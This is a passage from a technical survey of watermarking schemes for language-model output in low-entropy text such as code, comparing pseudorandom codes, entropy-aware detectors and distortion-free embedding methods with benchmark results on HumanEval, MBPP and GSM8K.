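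The codewords look random only if learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell noisy sums of secret binary digits from coin flips. Christ and Gunn need either LPN to resist even attackers with more than polynomial time (subexponential hardness) or a second assumption, known as planted XOR. After a reviewer pointed out that planted XOR was false for the settings in an earlier version of their paper, they changed the settings. Researchers still rely on LPN for these codes, including in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026).

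### Forced tokens as errors

The software embeds a codeword by letting each digit of the codeword influence one choice by the model. Suppose the model chooses between 0 and 1 and gives 1 a probability of 30 percent. If the codeword digit is 1, the software outputs 1 60 percent of the time, and if the digit is 0, it always outputs 0. The codeword digit is as unpredictable as a coin flip, so the overall chance of a 1 is still 30 percent, but the output now matches the codeword 80 percent of the time. The match rate is 100 percent for an even choice, 51 percent for a choice at 99 to 1, and 50 percent for a forced token, which is the same as for unrelated text.

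The finished text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword, and the code has to tolerate errors from forced tokens and any later editing. Christ and Gunn prove that their code tolerates any fixed error rate below one half, so in principle most of a text's tokens can be forced.

However, the text may need to be very long. If a share f of the digits are free (even choices) and the rest are forced, a group of t positions carries evidence only if all t are free, which happens with probability f^t. With groups of three and half the digits free, the detector needs about 1,000 groups to reach four standard deviations, even without the deliberate noise. With one digit in ten free, it needs 16 million. The codeword must have more digits than there are groups. Larger groups increase the required length further, but an attacker can find very small groups by trying every combination.

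A realistic vocabulary adds another difficulty. If the software encodes each token as 17 binary digits, an even choice between two tokens leaves one digit free and the other 16 forced. Christ and Gunn suggest giving common tokens shorter codes, but this helps only if the provider can roughly predict which tokens the model will use.

Deletions also shift every later digit out of position. To handle random deletions, Christ and Gunn encode each codeword digit as a block of random digits, most of which match it. The blocks then stay roughly aligned, and their majority digits tend to stay the same. The proof also assumes that the text has high entropy and repeats few words, which is not true of code and form letters.

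### A watermark that anyone can check

The detectors described so far need a secret key, so outsiders must rely on the provider. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) instead embeds a digital signature, a string of bits that only the provider can create but anyone can verify with a public key. The provider signs the opening of the answer and encodes the signature with an error-correcting code. For each resulting bit, the software generates a short block of text and redraws it until the block's hash matches that bit.

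In a predictable stretch, every redraw produces the same words, so the software accepts a wrong bit and continues. The error-correcting code repairs that bit during checking, so the signature can still be recovered when a less predictable text contains a quotation or set phrase. If the whole answer is predictable, about half the bits are wrong, which is too many to recover the signature.

Christ and Gunn describe the scheme's tolerance for edits as mild, but they argue that a public watermark should not survive editing, because someone could change a few words of a harmless answer to make it offensive and the result would still be attributed to the provider. They therefore embed a signature in a pseudorandom code and offer two tests. The public test confirms only passages that the model wrote word for word, while the provider's secret test still detects the watermark in edited text.

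### Edits chosen by an adversary

Random edits are a poor model of the changes someone would make to hide where a text came from. Golowich and Moitra proved that a watermark can survive a fixed percentage of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even when an adversary chooses them freely. In their scheme, each token stands for the position of a 1 in a binary codeword. The order of the tokens therefore hardly matters, and inserting or deleting a token affects one position instead of shifting all the later ones.

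Golowich and Moitra's scheme requires a large vocabulary and a lot of entropy. The average entropy per token must be a constant fraction of the maximum, which is almost 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. An even choice between two words supplies one bit. Some such condition is unavoidable, they explain, because if the share of tokens where the model has a choice shrinks toward zero as the text grows, an editor who can change a fixed percentage of the text can eventually overwrite all of those tokens.

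In *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) achieved robustness to edits of a small constant share of the text without needing a large vocabulary, even when the editor knows the key. They rely on the permuted codes conjecture that certain known codes look random once the provider secretly shuffles the positions and adds noise. They leave open whether more standard assumptions, such as LPN, would suffice for equally secure codes. Christ and colleagues also proved that if a watermark is undetectable, a user with flexible enough access to the model and enough queries can always obtain unmarked text.

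### One bit of entropy per free token

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, lowered the entropy requirement for robust schemes to a constant that does not depend on vocabulary size. In a long enough stretch of text, a fixed share δ of the tokens must have at least one bit of empirical entropy, meaning that the model gave the chosen token a probability of 50 percent or less. The other tokens can be fully predictable. If every choice is between one token with a probability of 80 percent and another with 20 percent, only the less likely tokens count when chosen, so δ is about one fifth.

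The method embeds one codeword digit in each token:

1. The key includes a secret labelling that assigns 0 or 1 to every token in the vocabulary. Each block of text, as long as one codeword, has its own labelling.
2. At each position, the software draws two candidates from the next-token distribution.
3. If their labels are the same, a coin toss decides.
4. If the labels differ, the software picks the candidate whose label matches the current codeword digit.

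This resembles a single match in SynthID-Text's tournament, except that the codeword determines which label wins. As long as the codeword looks random, both candidates are equally likely to win, so the model's probabilities do not change. The detector turns the text back into labels and tests whether they resemble a codeword.

When a token counts towards δ, the two candidates differ at least half the time, and different candidates have different labels half the time. The software can therefore embed the digit deliberately in at least a quarter of these tokens, while the rest match only by chance. The average error rate is at most 1/2 − δ/8. If one token in ten is an even two-way choice and the others are forced, the error rate is 48.75 percent, compared with 50 percent in unmarked text.

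The same method gives different guarantees depending on the code:

- **Random substitutions.** With the LPN-based code, the watermark survives the replacement of any fixed share of tokens below one half. Chance must select the tokens, and the editor must fix the replacement rule, such as a table of synonyms, before seeing the text.
- **Random substitutions and deletions.** The watermark also survives the random deletion of any fixed share of tokens below 100 percent, but only for "natural" prompts, where every token has the same, independent chance of a mismatch. Mazor and colleagues concede that this is rather unrealistic, because tokens in real language are correlated and often have low entropy. A code that tolerated adversarial substitutions together with random deletions would remove the condition, but they know of none with binary digits.
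- **Adversarial edits.** Under the permuted codes conjecture, the watermark survives a small constant share of arbitrary edits, provided that the free tokens are plentiful across a fixed share of the whole output. The tolerated share shrinks roughly as δ⁴. For δ = 0.1 that is about one edit in 10,000 tokens, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors.

There is also a limit to how much editing any scheme can tolerate. If every token is an even choice between two words, an editor who can change up to half of the tokens can turn a watermarked text into any of about half of all possible texts. A detector that flagged all of those would also flag about half of all random texts.

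| Scheme | Entropy needed | Edits tolerated | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | Total that grows with λ√L for L digits | Only those that leave a long stretch intact | One-way functions |
| Christ and Gunn | Constant share of the maximum per token | Random substitutions, and random deletions in varied text | LPN |
| Golowich and Moitra | Constant share of the maximum, with a large vocabulary | Constant share of adversarial edits | Local weak pseudorandom functions |
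| Christ, Golowich and colleagues | Constant share of the maximum per token | Small constant share of adversarial edits | Permuted codes |
| Mazor and colleagues | One bit in a constant share of tokens | Random substitutions, and random deletions for natural prompts | LPN |
| Mazor and colleagues, other code | One bit in a constant share of tokens across much of the output | Very small constant share of adversarial edits | Permuted codes |

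### What the guarantees mean for texts of ordinary length

These guarantees are asymptotic. Detection fails with negligible probability once λ and the text are large enough, but the guarantees don't establish whether a 500-token function is long enough. Mazor and colleagues' theorem on random substitutions requires a text of at least n codewords, where n is the security parameter, and a code that works at error rates extremely close to one half. With δ = 0.1 and a quarter of the tokens replaced, the error rate is about 49.85 percent.

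When one token in ten is an even two-way choice, a codeword embedded with the group-counting code has only a fortieth of the correlation of a perfect copy. The detector would need about 65 billion tokens to reach four standard deviations, even with no edits or deliberate noise and with groups of three, which are too small to be secure. A better code could reduce that number, but the Gumbel method needs only 6,400 tokens for the same kind of text. However, the Gumbel method does not hide the watermark from someone who queries the model repeatedly.

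## Experiments on generated code and on detectors that account for entropy

Researchers mostly use programming exercises to test watermarks on code. They have an openly available model solve the exercises with the watermark on, then run the detector on its answers and on solutions written by people. The human solutions give the false positive rate. The exercises also come with test cases, so the researchers can count how many watermarked programs still work.

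### The first results

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) made the first such measurements in *Who Wrote this Code?* They used StarCoder, a code model with 15.5 billion parameters, and three sets of Python problems: HumanEval (164 problems), MBPP (500) and DS-1000 (1,000 data-science tasks). The human solutions average only 57 tokens. They allowed the detector to wrongly flag at most 5 percent of these solutions.

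Without a watermark, StarCoder solved 33.4 percent of the HumanEval problems, 37.8 percent of MBPP and 26.3 percent of DS-1000. Lee and colleagues first looked for the green-list settings that gave the best detection while losing about one working program in ten. These settings detected 40.2, 17.8 and 15.2 percent of the watermarked programs. Stronger settings raised detection to between 65 and 79 percent, but StarCoder then solved only 25.3, 24.2 and 8.6 percent of the problems. In one program, the correct word after "return" was "sum", but it was on the red list, so the watermark pushed the model to "mean" and the program failed.

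The distortion-free watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues did almost no damage to the programs but was detected in only 4 to 9 percent of them. A higher temperature raised detection to 33 to 43 percent, but at that temperature even unwatermarked StarCoder solved only 18.3 percent of HumanEval. Detectors that look for machine style rather than a watermark caught 3 to 17 percent of the programs.

In *MARKMYWORDS*, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) measured how many tokens a detector needs to find a watermark. For book reports, stories and fake news articles by Llama 2 7B-chat, the green-list watermark needed a median of 60 tokens at a false positive rate of 2 percent, with no noticeable loss of quality. With the settings that worked best for prose, the watermark noticeably reduced quality on 300 coding problems from the APPS collection.

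At a stricter false positive rate of 1 percent, Lu and colleagues found that the plain green-list test detected 33.1 percent of StarCoder's HumanEval answers and 11.5 percent of its MBPP answers. It detected 98.5 percent of news articles written by another model, partly because the articles were longer, at about 200 tokens. Huang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes’ Rule Derived Detector*, repeated the test with a newer model, StarCoder2-7B, and found that it detected only 10.9 percent of HumanEval answers and 8.0 percent of MBPP answers.

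### Leaving out the forced tokens

Lee and colleagues also proposed a repair, called SWEET, which leaves predictable tokens out of both the watermark and the count:

1. Before each draw, the software computes the entropy of the next-token distribution.
2. If the entropy is above a fixed threshold, the software applies the green list. Otherwise it draws the token as usual.
3. The detector runs the finished text through the same model to recompute the entropy at each position.
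4. It ignores every token below the threshold and calculates the z-score from the rest.

In the earlier example of a 36-token passage with 30 forced tokens, the plain test gave a z-score of only 1.7, even though all six free tokens were green. SWEET would count only those six. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, unmarked text would average 1.5 green tokens out of six, with a standard deviation of 1.06, so z rises to 4.2. However, the z-score overstates the evidence when so few tokens count. Under a normal distribution, unmarked text would score this high about once in 90,000 passages, but all six tokens would be green by luck once in 4,096.

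With about the same allowance for broken programs, SWEET raised detection rates from 40.2 to 83.5 percent on HumanEval, from 17.8 to 59.0 percent on MBPP and from 15.2 to 38.4 percent on DS-1000. It also helped with C++, but in Java its detection rate was slightly lower than the plain watermark's (45.7 against 51.8 percent), while it left more programs working. These are best-case figures, because Lee and colleagues tried up to 60 combinations of settings and chose the best using the same problems they report results on.

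Raising the threshold protects more of the program and at first improves detection, but eventually leaves too few tokens to count. As the threshold rose, the share of names, such as variable names, among the watermarked tokens grew from 26 to 63 percent. This makes sense because programmers can choose names almost freely.

Other high-entropy tokens are riskier to change. In *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, Kim, Park and Han found that Python keywords, which control a program's logic, often have the highest entropy. A model may be unsure which keyword comes next even though only one of them makes the program work, so a watermark that influences the choice can break the program.

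### Weighting tokens by their entropy

SWEET treats a token just above the threshold exactly like one with thousands of plausible alternatives. Lu and colleagues replaced the threshold with a sliding scale, in a detector called EWD (entropy-based watermark detection). It works on text with an ordinary green-list watermark:

1. The detector runs the text through the model and computes each token's spike entropy.
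2. It subtracts the lowest possible spike entropy, so that a forced token gets a weight W of zero and a freer token gets a larger one.
3. It adds up the weights of the green tokens and compares the total with what unmarked text would give.

The score is the usual z-score with weights in place of counts:

z′ = (Σ W of green tokens − γ Σ W) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ W²)

Suppose four of the six free tokens in the example are green, each with weight 0.3, and the other two are red, each with weight 0.1. SWEET counts four green tokens out of six, which gives z = 2.4. EWD gives z = 3.2 because it puts less weight on the two red tokens, which were harder for the watermark to influence.

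Lu and colleagues calculated that, for 200-token low-entropy texts and a threshold of z = 2, the plain test would miss 84 percent, SWEET's way of counting 42 percent and EWD 33 percent. EWD improves on SWEET by less than SWEET improves on the plain test. In their experiment with StarCoder, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, SWEET and EWD were almost equal on HumanEval, at 45.5 and 46.6 percent detected, but EWD was clearly better on MBPP, at 56.7 against 40.9 percent. All three methods detected nearly every news article, so the weights matter mainly when much of the text is predictable.

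EWD took 0.08 seconds to check a 200-token text, twice as long as the plain test. Its main practical drawback is that the detector needs access to a language model.

### The evidence in an unlikely token

Huang and colleagues pointed out that entropy-based detectors discard some of the strongest evidence. Suppose the model is almost certain to continue a line of code with a red token, but the text contains a green one. An entropy-based detector gives this position little weight because the choice was nearly forced, even though a watermark would sometimes produce just such a surprising token. Their example is a program that tests whether a number is prime. Nearly everyone would write its check for even numbers as "n % 2 == 0", while the watermarked version has the equivalent but unusual "n % 2 < 1".

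Their detector, BRWD (Bayes' rule derived watermark detector), asks how much more likely each token would be with the watermark than without it:

1. A model computes the total probability q of all green tokens at each position, as it would be without the watermark.
2. If the actual token is green, the detector adds δ − ln(1 + (e^δ − 1)q) to the score.
3. If the token is red, it subtracts ln(1 + (e^δ − 1)q).
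4. It flags the text if the total exceeds a threshold.

With δ = 2, a green token adds 1.94 points if green tokens had a total probability of 1 percent, 0.57 points at 50 percent, and 0.01 points at 99 percent. A red token subtracts 0.06, 1.43 and 1.99 points in the same three cases. In a nearly forced position, a token of the expected colour therefore barely changes the score, while one of the unexpected colour changes it by almost 2 points. Lattimore's score for the Gumbel method likewise gives extra weight to rare events of this kind.

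Huang and colleagues prove that no other detector can achieve a higher detection rate at the same false positive rate. The proof assumes that the detector knows the model's probabilities exactly and that people write as the unwatermarked model does. The second assumption is false for human programmers, so a better detector could exist. The measured detection rates do not depend on this assumption, because the experiments set the threshold on real human solutions.

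At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the plain test detected 10.9 percent of StarCoder2-7B's watermarked HumanEval answers, EWD detected 44.5 percent and BRWD detected 63.9 percent. On MBPP, the rates were 8.0, 35.1 and 43.6 percent. BRWD's advantage over EWD on MBPP was much larger at a false positive rate of 5 percent, where BRWD detected 91.3 percent and EWD detected 66.4 percent.

The team also tested 500 mathematics word problems from the GSM8K collection. The plain test detected the watermark in 8.0 percent of answers by DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, a model specialised in mathematics, while EWD detected it in 52.6 percent and BRWD in 91.0 percent. For the general-purpose Llama 2-7B, the plain test detected 73.4 percent, and BRWD was hardly better than EWD (91.0 against 90.4 percent). The likely reason is that the specialised model is more certain of its next token. If so, a watermark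 that can be detected in a mediocre model's answers may be missed in those of a better model.

### Detection without the original model

SWEET, EWD and BRWD need next-token probabilities, ideally from the model that wrote the text. A provider can use its own model to compute these in a detection service, but it probably would not give the model to a university or platform that wants to run its own checks. A smaller substitute may give different probabilities. Detection was only slightly worse when Lee and colleagues used Llama 2-7B to check code from Llama 2-13B, but the two models were trained on the same data.

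Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Entropy*, trained a small model for this one task. It only has to predict whether the next token's entropy is high or low, which they found easier than predicting the exact value:

1. The software converts the preceding tokens back into ordinary text and splits them again for a small language model, so the method is not tied to one provider's vocabulary.
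2. The small model summarises the preceding text as a list of numbers.
3. A simple classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the next token's entropy is above the threshold. Its training labels come from the original model.
4. As in SWEET, the watermark and the detector use only the tokens above the threshold.

Gu and colleagues also adjust the threshold for each text. They start with a high threshold and lower it in steps, so that the watermark covers more tokens, and stop when a further step would produce fewer green tokens.

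Invisible Entropy's helper model has 130 million parameters, less than 1 percent of StarCoder's size. On HumanEval, at a false positive rate below 5 percent, Invisible Entropy detected 78.7 percent of the programs. SWEET detected 78.9 percent with the original StarCoder and 61.5 percent with a one-billion-parameter version. On MBPP, Invisible Entropy detected 53.4 percent, again close to SWEET with the original model, while EWD detected 56.7 percent even with the one-billion-parameter StarCoder. The HumanEval result is more informative because Gu and colleagues had trained the classifier on MBPP.

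Hong, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Signature filtering*, use no language model for detection at all. Their method learns which short token sequences tend to weaken the watermark score:

1. The provider collects about 1,000 watermarked texts and uses the key to find the colour of every token.
2. An optimisation program selects a list of sequences, such as pairs of adjacent tokens, whose removal would push as many of these texts as possible over the detection threshold. The list is called a signature.
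3. The detector first runs the plain test on a new text and flags it if z is at least 4.
4. Otherwise it deletes the listed sequences and repeats the test, provided at least 30 tokens remain.

In one example, filtering raised the z-score of a watermarked passage from 1.63 to 6.67 and that of an unmarked passage from −0.14 to 1.66. If the green list depends only on the preceding token, a given pair of tokens always has the same colour. A list of pairs that are usually red therefore contains information about the key, and deleting those pairs makes human text look greener too. The provider must also compute a new list whenever it changes the key.

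Hong and colleagues tested the method by having OPT-1.3B, a small general model, continue 50,000 Python snippets for 200 tokens each with a very weak watermark (δ = 0.5). The plain test detected 10 percent of the watermarked texts with almost no false positives. A single signature, learned from the first 1,000 texts, raised the detection rate to 89 percent and the false positive rate to 1 percent. With 50 signatures the rates were 99 and 4 percent, but every test text had also helped to create one of those signatures, so the result does not show how well they work on new texts.

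Even the rise from 10 to 89 percent overstates the benefit, because the two detection rates were measured at different false positive rates. If the threshold of the plain test were lowered so that it also had a false positive rate of 1 percent, it would detect roughly 65 percent, assuming that the scores of watermarked texts vary about as much as those of unmarked texts. Filtering did little for the Gumbel method, where one signature raised detection only from 31 to 32 percent.

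The first four rows in the table of main results come from Gu and colleagues' comparison, which used StarCoder. Without a watermark, StarCoder solved 33.4 percent of HumanEval and 37.8 percent of MBPP. The last two rows are from different models, so they can't be ranked against the others.

| Method | What the detector needs | Detection rate on code | Effect on working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
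| Plain green list, strong setting | Key | HumanEval 65%, MBPP 72%, at 5% false positives | Problems solved fall to 25.3% and 24.2% |
| SWEET | Key, threshold, original or similar model, ideally the prompt | 79% and 54%, at 5% | Fall to 30.1% and 32.2% |
| EWD | Key, original or similar model, ideally the prompt | 78% and 68%, at 5% | Fall to 29.5% and 29.3% |
| Invisible Entropy | Key, small entropy classifier | 79% and 53%, at 5% | Fall to 29.4% and 30.1% |
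| BRWD | Key, δ, original or similar model, ideally the prompt | 83% and 91%, at 5% (StarCoder2-7B) | Not measured; the detector itself changes nothing |
| Signature filtering | Key, list of token sequences learned for that key | 89% of Python snippets, at 1% (OPT-1.3B) | Not measured; the watermark was very weak |

On MBPP, the plain green list detects more programs than SWEET or Invisible Entropy, but only because its watermark setting is strong enough to break many more of them. SWEET mainly lets a provider reach a useful detection rate with less damage to the code.

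### The missing prompt

In most of these experiments, the detector received the programming problem along with the answer. In practice, it usually gets only the answer, and its entropy estimates can then be badly wrong. For example, if a request mentions a list "l" and a threshold "t", the model is almost certain to reuse those names, but a detector given only the finished function may assign them high entropy.

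The usual workaround is to replace the real prompt with a stock one, such as the opening line of a function called "solution" and a comment asking the model to generate a solution. Lee and colleagues averaged the results from five such prompts on HumanEval. SWEET detected less watermarked code with the stock prompts than with the real prompt, but still more than the plain test did.

Lu and colleagues tried one stock prompt on MBPP and reported F1 scores, which combine missed detections and false alarms. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, EWD's score fell from 0.83 to 0.60, which corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 74 to about 45 percent. SWEET's detection rate fell from 65 to about 43 percent. The plain test, which uses no prompt, stayed at 35 percent, so EWD and SWEET lost most of their advantage over it.

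Huang and colleagues tested this problem most thoroughly, using three datasets and a false positive rate of 1 percent. Without the prompt, BRWD's detection rate fell from 63.9 to 29.8 percent on HumanEval and from 43.6 to 28.9 percent on MBPP. The largest loss was in mathematics, where BRWD's rate fell from 91.0 to 27.3 percent and EWD's from 52.6 to 11.6 percent. The answer to a word problem repeats names and numbers from the question, which are hard to predict for a model that has not seen the question. BRWD still did better than the other detectors. The loss was smaller for longer texts, in which the earlier part of the answer gives the model some of the missing context.

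In their main tests, Gu and colleagues vary the size of the helper model but do not isolate the effect of a missing prompt. Signature filtering avoids this problem because it never estimates entropy during detection.

Lu et al. and Huang et al. note that the prompt is often available in exams and coursework, because the examiner knows the question. But a student may have reworded the question or added a half-finished program to it. For code found in a public repository or in malware, the prompt is usually unavailable. A provider could look it up if it stored all its users' conversations, but that would bring back the privacy problem that watermarks were meant to avoid.

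### What the benchmarks can and cannot show

HumanEval and MBPP are useful for comparing detectors because each method can examine the same programs, and the test cases reveal any damage the watermark does to the code. The plain test consistently misses most watermarked code unless the watermark is strong enough to break programs. Detectors that use information about entropy recover a good part of this lost detection.

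The exact percentages are less reliable because HumanEval has only 164 problems. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, only one human solution can be wrongly flagged, so a single unusual program can shift the threshold. The solutions are also short textbook functions, and for the easiest problems a model may write exactly the same code as a person.

Longer programs provide more evidence, but not always in proportion to their length. Lee and colleagues also tested ClassEval, a set of 100 tasks that each ask for a whole Python class. The human solutions average 352 tokens. The plain green list watermark was detected in 84 percent of the classes and SWEET in 92 percent, at a false positive rate below 5 percent and with a modest loss of working code. But they used a version of StarCoder trained to follow instructions, and its output was so predictable that they had to lower SWEET's threshold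 sharply and try values of δ up to 20. A δ of 20 multiplies a green token's weight by almost 500 million, compared with 7.4 for the common setting of δ = 2. The distortion-free watermark, which cannot be strengthened by raising δ, was detected in only 2 to 4 percent of the classes.

All the models in these experiments are small by current standards, and the original StarCoder solved only about a third of HumanEval. More capable models are probably more certain of their next token in routine code, as DeepSeekMath seems to be in mathematics. They also work as agents that write and revise many files, and none of these experiments tested a repository written this way. Such a repository could contain far more than the few thousand tokens a detector might need. But agents copy existing code and follow the project's naming conventions, so the number of free choices may grow much more slowly than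 the number of lines.

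## Experiments on better ways to write the mark into low-entropy text

A better detector can only recover evidence already in the text. Several research groups have instead changed how the software picks tokens, so that the same few choices carry more evidence.

To compare their methods, suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90 percent and the only alternative 10 percent, an entropy of 0.47 bits. In code, the alternative might be a harmless synonym or a bug.

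### One choice, coloured two ways

With an ordinary green list, both candidates get the same colour half the time, and the watermark then doesn't affect the choice. When only one candidate is green, a bias of δ = 2 raises its probability from 90 to 98.5 percent if it is the likely token, or from 10 to 45 percent if it is the unlikely one. Averaged over the four possible colourings, the model picks a green token 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in unmarked text.

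A balanced split always gives the two candidates different colours, which raises the share of green tokens to 71.8 percent and doubles the surplus. A text made entirely of such choices reaches an expected z-score of 4 after about 84 tokens, instead of 337.

However, the balanced split also distorts the output twice as much as the random split. The unlikely token appears 10 percent of the time without a watermark, 16.6 percent with the random split and 23.3 percent with the balanced one. Lowering δ to about 1.4 brings the balanced split back to 16.6 percent, where it produces 63.9 percent green tokens and needs 207 tokens for detection. At equal distortion, a little over a quarter of its advantage in green tokens over the random split remains, because the rest comes from disturbing the model more often.

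### Splitting the likely tokens evenly

Gu, Du and Grundy (2026), in *SSG*, built a balanced split for whole vocabularies. If m tokens are plausible, a random split puts them all on one side with probability 2^(1−m), which is a half for two tokens but only an eighth for four. The problem is therefore worst in low-entropy text. Their method, "sort-then-split by groups", works as follows:

1. The software ranks the tokens by their raw scores.
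2. It pairs the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on.
3. The key and the context decide which token of each pair is green.
4. The software adds δ to the green tokens as usual.

Pairing only the top two or four tokens works almost as well as pairing more, and is faster. If the top token has probability p₁, the green tokens always have a total probability between (1 − p₁)/2 and (1 + p₁)/2 before the boost. This range widens as p₁ approaches 1, so the guarantee weakens.

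On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, SSG raised the plain test's detection rate on HumanEval from 22.0 to 39.0 percent and the entropy-weighted detector EWD's rate from 32.9 to 50.6 percent. On MBPP, it raised EWD's rate from 57.4 to 74.3 percent. The largest gain for a specialised model was in mathematics, where the plain test's detection rate on DeepSeekMath-7B's answers rose from 41.7 to 90.9 percent, though the sample had only about 130 problems.

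SSG broke few additional programs. Qwen solved 31.8 percent of HumanEval without a watermark, 26.5 percent with the random split and EWD's settings, and 27.8 percent with SSG. Gu, Du and Grundy argue that quality stays the same because the average boost to the raw scores is the same, but the same boost can change the probabilities by different amounts, as in the two-token example. More likely, many of the extra substitutions were harmless, or HumanEval is too small to reveal a loss of one or two points.

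SSG's larger drawback is in detection, where even the plain test has to run the model to rebuild the ranking, and a wrong ranking produces wrong colours. Results were mixed when the detector had a stock prompt instead of the real one. Adding SSG lowered EWD's detection rate from 43.3 to 28.0 percent for Qwen on HumanEval, but raised SWEET's from 41.8 to 94.5 percent for Llama 3 8B on MBPP.

*WaterMod* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar ranking but puts the odd-ranked tokens in one group and the even-ranked tokens in the other. When entropy is low, its rule nearly always makes the group with the top token green. This protects quality but undermines the test, which assumes that half the tokens in unmarked text are green. In the two-token example, with a vocabulary of 100,000 and the rule's exponent set to 1, the likely token is green about 97 percent of the time, so the same model's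 unmarked output would be about 88 percent green. A high score may therefore show only that the text is predictable, unless the provider sets the threshold using equally predictable human text.

### Limiting the risk of a damaging token

*Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (Mao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes an older, distortion-free method called STA-1, for "sampling one then accepting". The software draws a token from the model's own distribution and keeps it if it is green. If the token is red, the software draws again and keeps the second token whatever its colour. This gives the same probabilities as a single match in SynthID-Text's tournament.

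In the two-token example, the likely token's probability rises to 99 percent if only that token is green, falls to 81 percent if only the alternative is green, and stays at 90 percent if they share a colour. The average over keys is still 90 percent, and the alternative's probability never exceeds 19 percent under any key. With the Gumbel method, the key determines the choice, so one key in ten always produces the unlikely token in that context.

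Mao and colleagues measure this risk as the variance of the top token's probability across keys, and prove that STA-1 has lower variance than three other distortion-free schemes when one token dominates. The difference matters most when a user asks for the answer again, because a scheme in which the key alone determines each token can repeat the same mistake every time.

This caution makes the signal weak. In the example, STA-1 produces 54.5 percent green tokens, so it would need almost 2,000 tokens to reach a z-score of 4. On HumanEval, a variant of Llama 2 7B solved 14.7 percent of the problems at the first attempt with STA-1, compared with 13.8 percent without a watermark. But the F1 score for detection was 0.53 at a threshold of z = 2. The ordinary green list with δ = 2 raised the F1 score to 0.74 but lowered the share of solved problems to 9.8 percent.

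A stronger version, STA-M, redraws red tokens up to M times where entropy is high. With M = 16, the F1 score rose to 0.73 and the model still solved 14.0 percent of problems at the first attempt. However, this version is no longer unbiased, and the model solved only 47.6 percent of problems within ten attempts, compared with 53.7 percent without a watermark.

### The most signal without distortion

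STA-1 is one distortion-free rule among many. Tsur and colleagues asked which rule gives the strongest signal when the model is nearly certain. At each position, the key and context produce a random value s, and a function f(x, s) gives every token x a score. The detector averages the scores of the tokens in the text. The goal is to find

max over f, min over P, max over couplings of (average score with the watermark − average score without it)

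The innermost step is to choose which token to output for each s, with the model's probabilities P held fixed, so that high scores come up as often as possible while each token keeps its total probability. This is called an optimal transport problem because it resembles shipping goods from warehouses with fixed stocks to shops with fixed orders. The middle step is to find the hardest distribution in which no token's probability exceeds a limit λ, where λ is at least one half. Tsur and colleagues prove that the hardest distribution has two tokens, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ, as in the example.

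The outer step chooses the scores. If they can only be 0 or 1, each token's scores for all k values of s form a string of k bits. The gap in average score is then (1 − λ)d/k, where d is the smallest number of positions in which any two strings differ. Coding theorists have long studied how to make d large, because messages that differ in many places are hard to confuse. For four tokens, the strings 000, 011, 101 and 110 work well because any two differ in two of the three positions. For a large vocabulary, the Plotkin bound limits d to just over half of k. SimplexWater uses a simplex code, which reaches this bound.

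With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the gap is 0.1 × ½, or five percentage points. This is only slightly more than STA-1's 4.5 points, and a z-score of 4 would require about 1,600 tokens. If the two candidates' strings differed at every position, the gap would be ten points and 400 tokens would be enough. But the strings for a whole vocabulary cannot all differ from one another at every position. The detector would need the model to identify the two candidates, as SSG does.

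HeavyWater gets more signal by allowing scores of any size. In the example, the software outputs the unlikely token for the tenth of the values of s at which its score most exceeds the likely token's. That tenth adds more to the total if the scores come from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values occasionally occur. Tsur and colleagues prove that the Gumbel method, which needs about 250 tokens in the example, is a special case of this design. HeavyWater draws its scores from a lognormal distribution, which has a heavier tail than the Gumbel distribution.

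The tests covered both watermarks on financial questions and code completion, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For code from Llama 2 7B, switching from a green-list watermark with δ = 2 to one of the new methods reduced distortion and strengthened the evidence of a watermark by up to 250 percent. Evidence is measured here as −log10 of the p-value, which is the probability that unmarked text would score as high.

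HeavyWater's improvement over the Gumbel method was much smaller. On long answers, the p-values averaged about 10^−8.1 for HeavyWater and 10^−8.0 for Gumbel, compared with 10^−5.0 for SimplexWater and 10^−1.5 for a green list with δ = 1. On short factual answers, none of these methods produced usable evidence. HeavyWater's p-values averaged 10^−1.6 on one set of questions, which about one in 40 unmarked texts would reach, and 10^−0.3 on another, which about half would reach.

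Solving the transport problem for every token slowed generation by about 30 percent, compared with 10 percent for the Gumbel method and the green list. A provider can also tilt the probabilities further towards high-scoring tokens, which strengthens both watermarks but means they are no longer distortion-free.

### Marking pairs of tokens

Treating several small choices as one larger choice can also make a watermark easier to detect. *TTMark* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies existing distortion-free watermarks to pairs of adjacent tokens. At low entropy, a pair gives about twice the signal of a single token, and the detector adds up half as many scores. The z-score therefore grows by a factor of about √2, which halves the length of text needed for detection.

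The gain is smaller when entropy is further from zero. Two successive choices at 90 to 10 give four possible pairs. A single tournament round needs about 1,200 tokens when applied to these pairs, compared with almost 2,000 when applied to single tokens.

Pairing tokens raised SynthID-Text's detection rate from 50.3 to 73.2 percent at a false positive rate of 0.001 percent, in tests with Llama 3.2 3B on news-like web text. To compute the probabilities of all pairs, the software must evaluate every plausible first token before choosing one, which it does in a single batch. Inserting one word can also misalign all later pairs, so edited text requires a more elaborate detector that searches for the right alignment. *TIDEmark* (2026) extends HeavyWater's transport approach to groups of tokens in diffusion language models.

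### Choosing between whole answers

A sentence may have several acceptable translations, but once the first few words of one are fixed, there may be almost no freedom in choosing the rest. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026) places the mark in the choice between complete sentences or programs.

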